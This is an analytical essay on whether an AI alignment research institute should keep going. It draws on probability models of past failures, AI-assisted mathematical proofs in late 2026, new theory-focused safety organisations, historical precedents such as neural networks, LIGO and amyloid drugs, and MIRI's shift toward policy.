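In early 2024 MIRI called it very unlikely that alignment research would succeed in time. A commenter replied that perhaps ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach, and that so few failures were not "overwhelming evidence" that the problem was out of reach. The commenter thought researchers might solve the technical part within ten years or even much sooner, and added that conceptual progress is often invisible to outsiders until somebody presents a finished idea.

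The second model supports this argument, provided the count is right. If fifteen people each spent ten years on original approaches, that is 150 researcher-years, and another 50 would have a 4.4% chance of success. A sceptic might count everyone who has worked on AI safety and arrive at, say, 3,000 researcher-years, which lowers the chance to 0.5%. Most of the disagreement is about which past work had a real chance of solving the problem. A researcher who spent three years making a chatbot more polite did not rule out any deep solution, so it would be wrong to count those years in full.

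But the lower count omits people who looked for an original approach to alignment and didn't find one. Such approaches may be rare because they are hard to find. Suppose a hundred able people each spent two years looking, found nothing and moved to other work without publishing. Nobody would include them among the ten to twenty, but their 200 researcher-years are also evidence that the problem is hard. Adding those years lowers the chance from 4.4% to 2.4%.

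People also disagree about how much fifteen failures prove. Suppose someone starts with a 50% chance that present-day researchers can solve alignment and, if they can, gives each independent attempt a 10% chance of success. After fifteen independent failures, the probability that alignment is solvable by these researchers falls to 17%. If the fifteen people shared so many assumptions that they made only three independent attempts, it is 42%. The commenter's point about shared assumptions therefore more than doubles the estimate, and it suggests that people with other backgrounds might do better.

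The common cause may also be a reason for pessimism. If all the attempts failed because nobody can test an alignment method on a superintelligence before one exists, a newcomer with fresh ideas will meet the same obstacle. If the cause is a mistaken assumption, only people who don't hold it have reason to be more optimistic. The hypothetical institute hired twelve people who believe in its approach. If they learned the subject from the fifteen who failed, they may spend the next five years repeating an old attempt.

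The institute's leaders can look for the common cause by asking where each attempt got stuck. If the attempts failed at different points, they were probably separate trials, and the pessimistic figure is closer to the truth. If they all failed at the same point, the leaders should ask whether any reasonable change of assumptions would get them past it. If they can name one, they have a reason to try again with different people or a different method, but not to carry on as before.

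Funders have begun to pay for this kind of variety. OpenAI gave about £5.6 million to The Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million for research in areas from computational complexity to game theory. OpenAI argued that if today's methods stop working on more capable systems, the field will need "foundational, conceptual, and uncorrelated work" from outside the large companies.

### What AI did in mathematics in late 2026

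Both models use past work to predict future work, which makes sense only if the researchers' tools stay much the same. The tools for mathematical approaches to alignment changed greatly in the last three months of 2026.

On 6 October, OpenAI released a large collection of new results from an unreleased model (OpenAI, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). The average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive consumer service. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). If each group stands for one problem, the model solved or advanced about 9% of the problems. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of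 the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed, and many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their subject. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of an argument. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent checking programs had accepted it.

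Anthropic followed on 2 December with an answer to the invariant subspace problem. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space (a space with well-defined lengths and angles) maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. An internal Claude model constructed an operator with no such subspace. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) rebuilt the Lean proof from scratch, ran it through three checkers and confirmed that the formal statement matched the original problem.

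These results matter to an institute that has spent years trying to prove theorems because, in the first model, AI tools would raise the yearly rate of success. If they tripled the invented institute's rate to 0.3 from now on, its chance of a solution within five years would rise from 13% to 26%. The chance that the approach is sound would stay at 33%, because the seven years without a solution happened at the old rate. Even much faster tools could not raise the institute's chance of a solution above 33%, because they would not help if the approach is unsound.

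In the second model, the tools let each researcher do more work. If twelve people could do the work of sixty, then in five years they would add 300 researcher-years instead of 60, and their chance of success would rise from 8% to 21%. The chance rises less than fivefold because each further researcher-year adds less than the one before.

The same tools reduce the share of progress that would not happen without the institute. If anyone with a strong model can prove a clearly stated theorem in an afternoon, the institute adds little by proving it first. It adds more by working out which theorem would help make an AI system safe and stating it precisely enough for a model to start proving it.

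### Two organisations betting on theory

Resolution is the largest new effort to combine theory with automated research. Researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies how neural networks learn, founded it in June 2026 under the name Sequent. They want stronger reasons for confidence than tests on existing models can provide, ideally before anyone trains a superintelligence. They plan to employ 40 to 80 people within two years.

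In July, Resolution announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. The base sum is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the researchers need. The funder confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires (2026).

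Resolution's founders plan to pursue several approaches in parallel and hope that at least one succeeds. They do not claim to know of one that will probably work. If an organisation has five independent approaches, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 41%. But approaches can also fail for a shared reason, and five that rest on the same mistaken assumption are not much better than one.

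The founders also expect their approaches to fill each other's gaps. One approach is debate, a training method in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. Game theory might show that honest argument is the systems' best strategy, but that result is useless if ordinary training never leads them to it. A theory of how networks learn could show whether training does. Resolution put researchers from both fields in one organisation because groups that exchange ideas every six months would do so very few times before superintelligence arrives.

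The case for automation depends on being able to check what it produces. An AI agent can produce far more experiments and arguments than people can read, and many will be wrong. Resolution's researchers want to filter them twice, by testing theories in experiments and by asking whether a theory explains the experimental results. They write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". They also admit that automation may not work in time, and that their theories will describe simplified systems, so even a correct proof will leave doubt about a real one.

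RESI is making a similar bet with people from a different field. Two of its founders, Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan, are cryptographers, and Goldwasser co-invented zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a statement is true without revealing why. The third, Adam Tauman Kalai, left OpenAI's safety team to start the institute. RESI plans to use AI agents from the beginning to suggest ideas, look for weaknesses in definitions, and write and check proofs.

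RESI's answer to whether this will be fast enough begins "It has to be", which expresses a need but gives no evidence about the odds. The founders argue that cryptography moved quickly once the right people concentrated on the right questions, and that AI tools will speed things up further. In terms of the first model, they are arguing for a high r. A new institute can also hope for more from its first years than an old one with the same approach, because it has no record of failure. But if other groups have tried a similar approach, the calculation should include the years they spent on it.

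### Proofs or definitions

How much these organisations gain from AI depends on what was holding theorists back. The AI systems of late 2026 did best on problems that mathematicians had already stated exactly. In the extreme case of the Riemann hypothesis, experts had vetted the statement in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, so software could check the finished proof against it. Nobody has written a statement of the alignment problem that experts accept in the same way.

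A small mistake in a definition can make a proof worthless. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is a whole number greater than 2. A programmer can write this in two lines of Lean that look right and that the computer accepts as a statement. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. In this case the mistake would soon show, because nobody could prove the statement.

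With alignment, a mistaken definition might instead make the theorem too easy to prove. Suppose a researcher defines a safe AI system as one that never takes an action its developers have forbidden. An AI prover might show that some design meets this definition. The proof could be flawless and still give no protection against a harmful action that nobody thought to forbid.

Mathematicians can often test a definition against a theorem they already believe. Xena describes a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a result about the building blocks of symmetry. The formal statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the crucial ones carefully. Because mathematicians already accepted the theorem, the best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works. Alignment researchers have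 no comparable set of accepted theorems for testing a new definition of safety.

Definitions may be the harder part of ordinary mathematics as well. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis (2026) recalls a favourite theorem whose proof takes only a few pages once the preliminaries are right. Resolution's founders think that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and wrote at the launch that AI systems did not yet have the judgement of the best human researchers. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) call AI "remarkably good at proving theorems" but argue that much of the value of mathematics lies in understanding results and adjusting the concepts behind them.

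The Riemann proof complicates this picture, because it contains new ideas that the Lean and Mathlib communities hope others will explain. AI systems can evidently help to find new concepts on the way to a fixed goal. But Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the work took months of expert guidance, and people have barely begun to understand the result. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein's 265-page guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), written with the help of three AI systems, still leaves thirteen steps unproved. This lack of understanding matters less for a question about prime numbers, where the answer is valuable in itself, than for alignment, where engineers must know which assumptions a guarantee needs before they can build a system that satisfies them.

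Faster proofs can also help people find better definitions. RESI's founders expect definitions and constructions to develop together, as they did in cryptography, where an impossibility proof might show that researchers had asked for the wrong thing. A theorist who once needed six months to discover that a definition had absurd consequences might now find out in a day and try another. This most helps theorists who already have several candidate definitions.

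The hypothetical institute can estimate how much it would gain from AI by looking at how its researchers spend their time. Suppose they spend 40% of it on proofs and the rest on deciding what to prove. If AI did all the proofs instantly, the work would go 1.7 times as fast, and the chance of success within five years would rise from 13% to 19%. If proofs took up 80% of their time instead, the work would go five times as fast and the chance would rise to 30%.

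MIRI's engineering-heavy project would probably have gained little from faster proofs, since its staff were trying to become less confused and had few exact statements to prove. Programs can also cooperate by reading each other's code, and Levine's open problem is how long a proof they must be able to search for. That problem, by contrast, is already precise enough to give to a machine.

The institute's leaders could therefore give the best available model every open question that their researchers can state exactly. If the answers bring a solution visibly closer, the lack of proofs was the main obstacle, and the old estimate of the chance of success was too low. If the model answers most of the questions and the researchers still cannot say what conditions a safe system would have to satisfy, they lack a definition, and the leaders should not count on faster proofs to supply it.

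## What long research efforts in other sciences show

If the hypothetical institute's leaders announce a 13% chance of success within five years, some of their staff will reply that experts once dismissed neural networks too. They are appealing to the precedent of researchers who kept going for decades against expert opinion and turned out to be right.

### Counting the failures as well

Survivorship bias is the mistake of judging only by the cases that succeeded because the others are no longer visible. Suppose 200 research groups reach their seventh year without a solution, all of them carry on, and ten eventually succeed. If historians write only about those ten, their readers would think that persistence always succeeds, when here it succeeded 5% of the time. All 200 groups ignored their critics, so ignoring critics doesn't predict which groups will succeed.

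A feature of the successful groups is informative only if it was rarer among the failures. Suppose nine of the ten successful groups could measure their progress, but only 38 of the 190 failed groups could. Then 19% of the groups that could measure their progress succeeded, compared with fewer than 1% of those that couldn't. Staff who cite a precedent should therefore be able to say what set it apart from the failures, and whether their own organisation has the same advantage.

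It also helps to choose projects by when they began, regardless of their outcome. In 1994 the US Congressional Research Service reviewed 30 large government science projects from the previous fifteen years, including completed, ongoing and cancelled ones. *CRS Analyzes Federal Big Science Projects* (American Institute of Physics, 1994) reports that all the cancelled projects had large increases in their estimated cost.

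A project can be cancelled even if the idea behind it is sound. In 1993 Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas, when it was almost 20% complete. AIP reported that Congress set aside $640 million to close it down, exactly what the government had requested for another year of building. In 2012 physicists in Europe used another machine to find the Higgs boson, one of the collider's main targets. Budget overruns can also mislead. Inside Science's *How To Kill A Gravitational Wave* (2016) points out that many of them followed earlier decisions by Congress to give projects less money than they needed.

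Neural networks, the search for gravitational waves and the amyloid theory of Alzheimer's disease are three of the best-known cases of scientific persistence. Their records are good enough to show what researchers and funders knew during the years without success. But because these cases are famous, they cannot show how often persistence works. They also cannot show what the same people would have achieved on other problems.

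### Neural networks

A neural network is a program made of simple connected units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections. Frank Rosenblatt described an early version, the perceptron, in 1958. *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) quotes an estimate that perhaps a hundred groups were soon experimenting with it.

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book of proofs about what simple perceptrons cannot do. The best-known example has two inputs, each either on (1) or off (0). The perceptron multiplies them by weights w₁ and w₂, adds the results, and switches on if the total is greater than a threshold θ. Suppose it should switch on only when exactly one input is on. Then w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than θ. It must also stay off when both inputs are off, so θ cannot be negative. But then w₁ + w₂ is also greater than θ, so the perceptron wrongly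 switches on when both inputs are on. A second layer of units solves the problem, but researchers had no widely known way to train one.

Support moved from neural networks to symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit symbols and rules. *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning* (2021) attributes the quick decline of neural network research to Minsky and Papert's campaign against it. According to *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018), symbolic researchers had "almost undisputed control" of funding, graduate programmes, journals and conferences in the 1970s and early 1980s.

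Historians disagree about how much the proofs contributed to the turn against neural networks. Olazaran, a sociologist who studied the controversy, argues that the official verdict against them resulted from symbolic AI's rise as an institution with its own money and authority. Researchers rewrote the official history after neural networks revived in the late 1980s. Papert likened the standard version to a fairy tale in Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?*. Anyone who uses the story as a precedent is relying on an account that took shape after the outcome was known.

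A few small groups carried on, including those of David Rumelhart, James McClelland, Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski. In 1986 Rumelhart and colleagues described backpropagation, a method that calculates how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. Researchers could now train networks with several layers. Interest grew and then fell again, because the networks did not deliver the promised industrial applications. *Modeling the 3D Milky Way using Machine Learning* (2020), an astronomy text, puts this down to a lack of computing power and training data.

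The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) supported some of the researchers who stayed. Hinton moved to Canada in 1987 partly because CIFAR offered him a fellowship. In 2004 Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others persuaded the institute to start a programme on neural computation (CIFAR, 2024), which cost about $10 million over ten years. The institute did not commit to the programme indefinitely, and CIFAR's *Learning in Machines & Brains* lists renewals in 2008, 2014, 2019 and 2025.

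The breakthrough came in 2012 in the ImageNet competition, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. A program made an error if the right category was not among its five best guesses. The network built by Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry.

Persistence only partly explains the 2012 result, which no amount of determination could have produced in 1975 or 1986. The students trained their network on 1.2 million labelled photographs, using two graphics processors for five to six days. If the computing power that a given sum could buy doubled every two years, it grew about 8,000-fold between 1986 and 2012. Six days of training would then have taken about 135 years on equally expensive equipment from 1986. A commenter on *The Perceptron Controversy* adds that special hardware for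 neural networks was possible in the early decades but would have been unavoidably expensive.

The groups that persisted contributed the training method and people who knew how to make it work. Their work probably brought the breakthrough forward, but nobody can say by how many years. A Swiss group had already won a traffic-sign recognition contest in 2011 with similar networks on graphics processors, so the delay might have been short if only the Toronto group had given up. It would have been longer if every group had given up in 1970, because someone would have had to rediscover the methods.

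Symbolic AI researchers also persisted, with far more funding, but hardly anyone cites them as a reason to persist. A student in 1975 looking for a long research effort with a great future could have chosen either side.

### Gravitational waves

Albert Einstein predicted in 1916 that violent events in space would produce gravitational waves, which slightly stretch and squeeze everything they pass through. The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) looks for them with two detectors, in Louisiana and Washington State. Each sends laser light along two arms 4 kilometres long and compares the returning beams. LIGO's director, David Reitze, told Congress that a wave changes the arms' length by about a billionth of a billionth of a metre (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, *Unlocking the Secrets of the Universe*, 2017).

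By the 1970s astronomers had indirect evidence that gravitational waves existed, from pairs of neutron stars (dense dead stars) whose orbits were shrinking. It was uncertain whether anyone could build a good enough detector, and one method had already failed. In 1969 Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland announced that he had detected the waves with large aluminium bars, but other physicists could not reproduce the result.

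The US National Science Foundation (NSF) paid for prototypes of laser detectors in the 1970s, and its board approved LIGO in 1990. According to AIP's *LIGO* (1999), Congress refused the construction money that year and left the project with $500,000 for research. A year later it granted the full $23.5 million the government had requested. Construction began in 1994 and cost almost $300 million.

LIGO started observing in 2002 and found no gravitational waves for years. *Compact Binary Coalescences in the Band of Ground-based Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (2009) reports that by autumn 2007 LIGO had collected two years of data at the sensitivity its designers had promised. In 2008 the NSF and Congress nevertheless approved $200 million for an upgrade, Advanced LIGO.

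They had good reason to, because physicists could measure the detectors' sensitivity without detecting a wave. From the background noise, they could calculate how far away two neutron stars could collide and still produce a detectable signal. The limit was about 108 million light-years for the original detectors and 1.45 billion for the planned upgrade. A detector that reaches 13.5 times as far covers about 2,500 times the volume of space. Given how often such stars collide, *Predictions for the Rates of Compact Binary Coalescences* (2010) estimated the likely number of detections at 0.02 a year before the upgrade and 40 a year after it.

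Counting collisions that involve black holes raised the forecast for the original detectors to about 0.03 detections a year, or one in 30 years, according to *Gravitational waves from compact binaries* (2011). At that rate, the chance of detecting nothing in two years was 94% even if the method worked. By Bayes' rule, someone who started with a 50% belief that the method would work should have lowered it only to 48% after two years without a detection.

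The forecast also set out what would count as failure. For Advanced LIGO at full sensitivity, the most pessimistic estimate was one detection a year. Even at that rate, the chance of three years without a detection was only 5%. After such a gap, supporters could not easily have asked for more time on the same grounds.

The test never became necessary, because on 14 September 2015 LIGO recorded the collision of two black holes 1.3 billion light-years away, as Reitze told Congress. The improved detectors had been expected by 2014 or 2015, according to the 2009 paper, so the upgrade was on time. LIGO says it was also on budget. At the time of the detection, the detectors had reached only about a third of their planned sensitivity. The early success involved some luck, since astronomers had not known that such pairs of black holes were common.

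The whole project cost about $1.1 billion, according to Inside Science. When the NSF proposed it, other physicists and astronomers feared for their projects and grants. The NSF eventually created a separate account for building large facilities, which gave ordinary research grants some protection.

### The amyloid hypothesis

In Alzheimer's disease, protein fragments called amyloid-beta build up in the brain and form plaques. The amyloid hypothesis, which took its modern form in 1992, holds that this build-up starts a chain of damage that ends in dementia. Yassine (2026), in *Have We Misunderstood Amyloid?*, explains the strongest argument for it: mutations affecting amyloid cause a rare inherited form of the disease. Drug companies hoped that removing amyloid would also help patients without these mutations.

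The trials failed for years. The table's figures for seven antibodies, which are proteins designed to attach to amyloid, come from *Amyloid-beta-targeting monoclonal antibodies in early Alzheimer's disease* (Santos and da Silva, 2026). The last column allows only a rough comparison because the trials used different thresholds and lengths of treatment.

| Antibody | Trials | Status in 2026 | Patients whose scans ended up below the amyloid threshold |
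|---|---|---|---|
| Bapineuzumab | 4 | Never approved | Removed no plaque |
| Solanezumab | 2 | Never approved | Removed no plaque |
| Crenezumab | 2 | Never approved | No significant change in plaque |
| Gantenerumab | 4 | Never approved | 27–28% |
| Aducanumab | 3 | Withdrawn in 2024 | 31–48% |
| Lecanemab | 1 | Approved | 67% |
| Donanemab | 1 | Approved | 80% |

Eight of the 17 trials tested antibodies that did not clear plaque, so they could not show whether clearing it helps patients. Supporters of the hypothesis could fairly blame the drugs for those results. Gantenerumab's results were harder to blame on the drug. On average it reduced amyloid by about as much as lecanemab did, although over a longer period, and still produced no clear benefit.

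The lecanemab trial gave 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's either the drug or a placebo for 18 months. Doctors rated their memory and everyday abilities on a scale from 0 to 18, where higher scores are worse. The placebo group worsened by 1.66 points and the lecanemab group by 1.21, a difference of 0.45 points, or 27%. If decline is steady, patients on the drug took 18 months to lose what the placebo group lost in about 13. Donanemab's advantage in its own trial was 0.67 points.

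These differences are probably real, but patients might not notice them. Researchers have estimated that a change must be at least 1 point to matter to people with mild cognitive impairment, the stage before dementia, and at least 2 points to matter to people with mild dementia. The drugs also have risks. Scans showed swelling or fluid in the brains of 12.6% of patients on lecanemab and 24% of those on donanemab.

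In April 2026 Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, combined the results of the 17 trials, with 20,342 participants in total. Its review, *Are medicines (anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies) that reduce the build-up of abnormal proteins*, calls the effect on thinking and dementia severity "trivial" and advises researchers to work on other mechanisms. Many Alzheimer's researchers objected. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) noted that 15 of the 17 trials tested drugs that had failed or left the market. Tijms, van Harten and colleagues (2026) argued in *Analytical framing of Amyloid beta monoclonal antibody trials in Alzheimer's disease* that an average over such different antibodies is hard to interpret. *Beyond the Cochrane review* argues that the approved drugs have meaningful benefits because patients keep some independence and their carers have less to do.

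The critics are right that the average cannot show that removing amyloid is useless, because so many of the drugs did not remove it. But Santos and da Silva, who make the same objection, also point out that lecanemab and donanemab fall short of the usual thresholds even when judged separately. They cite an analysis that estimates a benefit of about 0.06 points for every 10 units of amyloid removed. At that rate, a drug would have to remove about 167 units to gain one point within the length of a trial. Donanemab removed 88, and by then four in five patients were already below the amyloid threshold. Removing more amyloid at this stage of the disease would therefore add little benefit.

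Two possibilities remain for supporters of the hypothesis. The first is that the benefit may grow with time. In the manufacturer's own analysis, patients who started lecanemab late had not caught up after three years with those who started early. *Morbus Alzheimer*, published in Deutsches Ärzteblatt in November 2026, reported that the effect may last for five years, while *More Evidence That Anti-Amyloid Alzheimer's Drugs Are a Bust* (Simons, 2026) reported on a new study that casts doubt on any meaningful long-term change. The second possibility is that treatment has to begin before symptoms do. Two large trials testing this had not reported results by September 2026.

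Regulators are divided as well. The European Medicines Agency first rejected both drugs, then approved them for a restricted group of patients. In draft guidance of June 2025, England's health technology assessor did not recommend either drug for routine use, but it reopened the question in March 2026 after appeals.

Critics also say that the amyloid hypothesis crowded out other ideas. Yassine finds it striking that so much of the industry chose the same strategy, but companies may have chosen it because amyloid had the best evidence and was easy to measure. To prove crowding out, critics would need to find promising proposals that funders rejected because they weren't about amyloid.

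The drug diranersen reduces tau, another protein involved in the disease. In a mid-stage trial, patients on one dose had declined 38% less after 96 weeks than those who began on placebo, a difference of 1.09 points on the same scale, according to Volpe (2026), in *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline*. These are interim results, and a larger trial may find a smaller effect. If they hold up, patients lost out for every year that concentrating on amyloid delayed research on tau, a neglected alternative. The field now has 158 candidate drugs in 192 trials, according to Medical Daily's *Alzheimer's Treatment Is Entering a New Era* (2026).

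### Comparing the three cases

| | Neural networks | LIGO | Amyloid drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable progress on the way | Some, such as training several layers from 1986 | Yes, in sensitivity | In plaque removal, but long without a clear benefit to patients |
| Reason why success might come later | More computing power and data, with no date | A planned upgrade with forecast detection rates | More complete removal, then earlier treatment |
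| Cost of waiting | Low, about $1 million a year for the Canadian programme | About $1.1 billion in total | Large trials, risks to participants and possible delay to other treatments |
| Room for rivals | Little, and neural networks were the rival | Protected in part by a separate building budget | Limited by the industry's shared strategy, wider by 2026 |

LIGO is the best precedent for persistence, but also the hardest to imitate. Its staff could track their progress with a number that improved every time they reduced the noise, and well-tested physics connected that number to the goal. Amyloid researchers could also measure plaque, but they were still trying to establish that reducing it improved memory. MIRI's scores from 1 to 5 had a similar weakness.

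The reasons for expecting later success differed just as much. Hinton predicted that research on neural networks would "sooner or later" arrive at the methods that evolution had found. He was broadly right about the direction, but he gave no date that a funder could plan around. LIGO's physicists named an upgrade, a year and a detection rate. The invented institute can try to be as specific about AI tools for mathematics. "With this year's models we expect to settle four of our ten open questions by June" could be checked in July, while "Better tools will help us" has no deadline, like Hinton's prediction.

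A vague reason for persisting is easier to accept when the research costs little. Canada could afford to support neural networks without knowing when they would work, because the programme was small and came up for renewal every few years. By contrast, building a tenth of LIGO would not have produced a tenth of the detections. An institute that pays for little beyond its theorists' salaries is more like the Canadian programme, unless it employs a large share of the people who could do other urgent work. How many researchers should stay on the agenda is a separate question, but neural network research survived the 1970s with only a few small groups.

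The biggest difference between these cases and AI alignment is the time available. Neural network research took 43 years to get from Minsky and Papert's book to the ImageNet result, LIGO took about 40 to get from the first plans to a detection, and the amyloid hypothesis took about 30 to lead to a drug with a modest effect. The invented institute has about four years left for research. Staff who cite these precedents need to explain why their own wait will be about a tenth as long.

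## Comparing the agenda with the best alternative

The invented institute's leaders can't tell from a 13% chance of success within five years whether they should stop. If the twelve researchers could do something far more valuable, even a 60% chance might not justify staying. If everything else open to them is nearly hopeless, 13% may be the best chance they will get. The leaders therefore need a figure for staying and a figure for the best alternative:

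value of staying = chance of success × value if successful × counterfactual share

value of the alternative = chance of success × value if successful × counterfactual share × output left after switching

The institute's best alternative is to build tests that catch dangerous AI models. Its leaders value a full solution to alignment at 100 points and a good set of tests at 40, because tests can keep a bad system off the market but don't show anyone how to build a safe one. Hardly anybody else pursues the institute's approach to alignment, so the leaders think only 10% of the value of a solution would arrive without the institute. Several groups already build tests, so they think half of the value of tests would. They also expect their theorists to produce half their usual output for three of the next five years, which would reduce their five-year output to 70% of the usual total.

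| | Chance of success | Value if successful | Counterfactual share | Output left after switching | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay with the agenda | 0.13 | 100 | 0.9 | no switch | 11.8 |
| Build tests | 0.4 | 40 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 5.6 |

Staying is worth about twice as much as building tests, even though building tests is three times as likely to succeed. The result for staying uses the unrounded chance of 13.06%.

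### Which inputs decide the result

All these inputs are guesses, so the leaders should find out how wrong each one would have to be to change the decision. Even if the theorists could start building tests tomorrow with no loss of output, the tests would be worth 8 points, compared with 11.8 for staying. If instead nobody else were building tests, they would be worth 11.2, and staying would still be slightly better. For switching to match staying, the chance that the tests succeed would have to rise from 40% to 84%.

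The decision is more sensitive to the chance of solving the original problem, which has to fall only to 6.2% before the tests are better. The two models of past failure give chances on both sides of that line:

| Assumption | Chance of a solution | Value of staying |
|---|---|---|
| Sound approach or dead end, five years left | 13% | 11.8 |
| The same, four years left | 11% | 9.8 |
| Unknown difficulty, five years left | 8% | 6.8 |
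| Sound approach or dead end, two years left | 6% | 5.4 |
| Unknown difficulty and a possible dead end, five years left | 3% | 3.0 |

Staying with the agenda is clearly better with five years left, and also with the four years that the median forecast leaves for research, but it is clearly worse if the chance of a solution is only 3%. The leaders would therefore gain more from spending another month estimating the chance of a solution than from spending it estimating the cost of retraining.

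With only two years left, the value of staying falls to 5.4 points, just below the 5.6 for the tests. But this assumes that the shorter deadline doesn't hurt the tests too. If the theorists work at half their usual output for both years, the last factor falls from 0.7 to 0.5 and the tests are worth only 4 points, so the institute should stay. It should also stay if the deadline instead lowers the tests' chance of success from 40% to 38%. An organisation that wants to change course because time is short should first check that it can finish the new work in time.

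The value of a solution is harder to estimate because it depends on what the institute is offering. Großmann argues that nobody can solve alignment once and for all, which suggests that even a successful institute would end up with a specific guarantee for a specific kind of system. If that guarantee is worth 40 points, staying is worth 4.7, which is less than the tests are worth. Staying and the tests are equally good if the guarantee is worth 48 points.

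Better AI tools raise one input and lower another. If they triple the yearly rate of success, the chance of a solution within five years rises to 26%. But if other groups can use the same tools to find the solution soon afterwards, the institute's share might fall from 0.9 to 0.45. Staying would then be worth 11.6, almost the same as before. So even if the institute's leaders are right that their field is about to speed up, that may not give them a stronger reason to stay in it.

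### Who should build the tests

The institute also has to consider what other organisations will do. Suppose that in a year it could produce 8 points of value from theory or 10 from tests, and that a neighbouring laboratory could produce 1 from theory or 7 from tests. The institute is better than the laboratory at both tasks, and it is better at tests than at theory. It should still do the theory if the laboratory builds the tests, because together they would produce 15 points, compared with 11 if they swapped. The institute gives up 2 points by choosing theory, whereas the laboratory would give up 6, so theory is the institute's comparative advantage.

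They could also both build tests, but they would catch many of the same faults. Suppose this overlap reduces their combined total from 17 points to 12. The laboratory would have produced 7 of those points alone, so the institute adds only 5, half of the 10 points its tests would be worth if nobody else built any. The institute's leaders might have arrived at a counterfactual share of 0.5 this way.

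If the laboratory closes, the institute should build tests, since 10 is more than 8. The leaders should therefore ask the laboratory about its plans before they decide. Otherwise each organisation may leave the tests to the other, or both may build the same ones.

### MIRI's move to policy and communications

MIRI's leaders compared their options qualitatively. After their 2017 research push failed, they spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans while supporting their existing research on a smaller scale. In 2023 they prioritised policy and communications, and their new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained why in January 2024.

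MIRI had become less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time, because the field had made little progress compared with what it needed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT, were also better than some of MIRI's staff had expected, which suggested that less time remained.

MIRI had put much more hope in technical solutions than in policy, because the obstacles to an international agreement seemed so great. It became more hopeful about policy when the public took its warnings more seriously than it expected. In March 2023 *TIME* published an article by Yudkowsky that called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs, which was the magazine's most visited page for a week. The heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. Bourgon attended a US Senate forum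 that the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking the guests how likely they thought doomsday was.

MIRI still thought policy work "very unlikely to save us", but rated every other plan it knew of as even less likely to. This is a sound reason to choose a plan, because only the comparison matters. Suppose policy work has a 2% chance of success and alignment research has 0.5% (MIRI published no such figures). If success would be equally valuable either way, and MIRI's share of it would be the same, policy work is worth four times as much. But if MIRI's share of a policy success were only an eighth of its share of a research success, research would be worth twice as much.

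Thiergart's dissent, in a footnote to the announcement, was partly about that share. Thiergart agreed that MIRI could help in the short term with a push for regulation, but thought other organisations were failing to supply technical arguments, ideally based on experiments, for government scientists, regulators and decision makers in AI companies. In Thiergart's view, MIRI could perhaps make a unique contribution here, for example by using agent foundations to develop theory for safety standards. Thiergart also expected more from influencing the companies and building a scientific consensus than from hoping for major regulation within one to three years.

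The announcement allowed for some of this, since MIRI planned some technical alignment research and research to support its policy work. Its technical governance team, which studies how governments could monitor and halt the development of dangerous AI, does roughly the kind of work Thiergart wanted. The remaining disagreement was about whether MIRI should put more of its effort into public persuasion or technical evidence for specialists.

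MIRI also had a smaller goal in case no government agreed to a halt. It wanted governments to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project later. Partial results like this make a plan more valuable, as they do for research, so the leaders of the invented institute should count them on both sides of their comparison.

### What the move produced

For most of 2024 MIRI had little to show. When it reported on its progress at the end of that year, a reader complained that the post contained hardly any details of what MIRI had done. A member of the communications team replied that much of the year had gone into "revving up", which included hiring, forming teams and moving to a larger office. MIRI had begun to reduce its alignment research, its old main project, in late 2020, nearly five years before the first big product of its new one.

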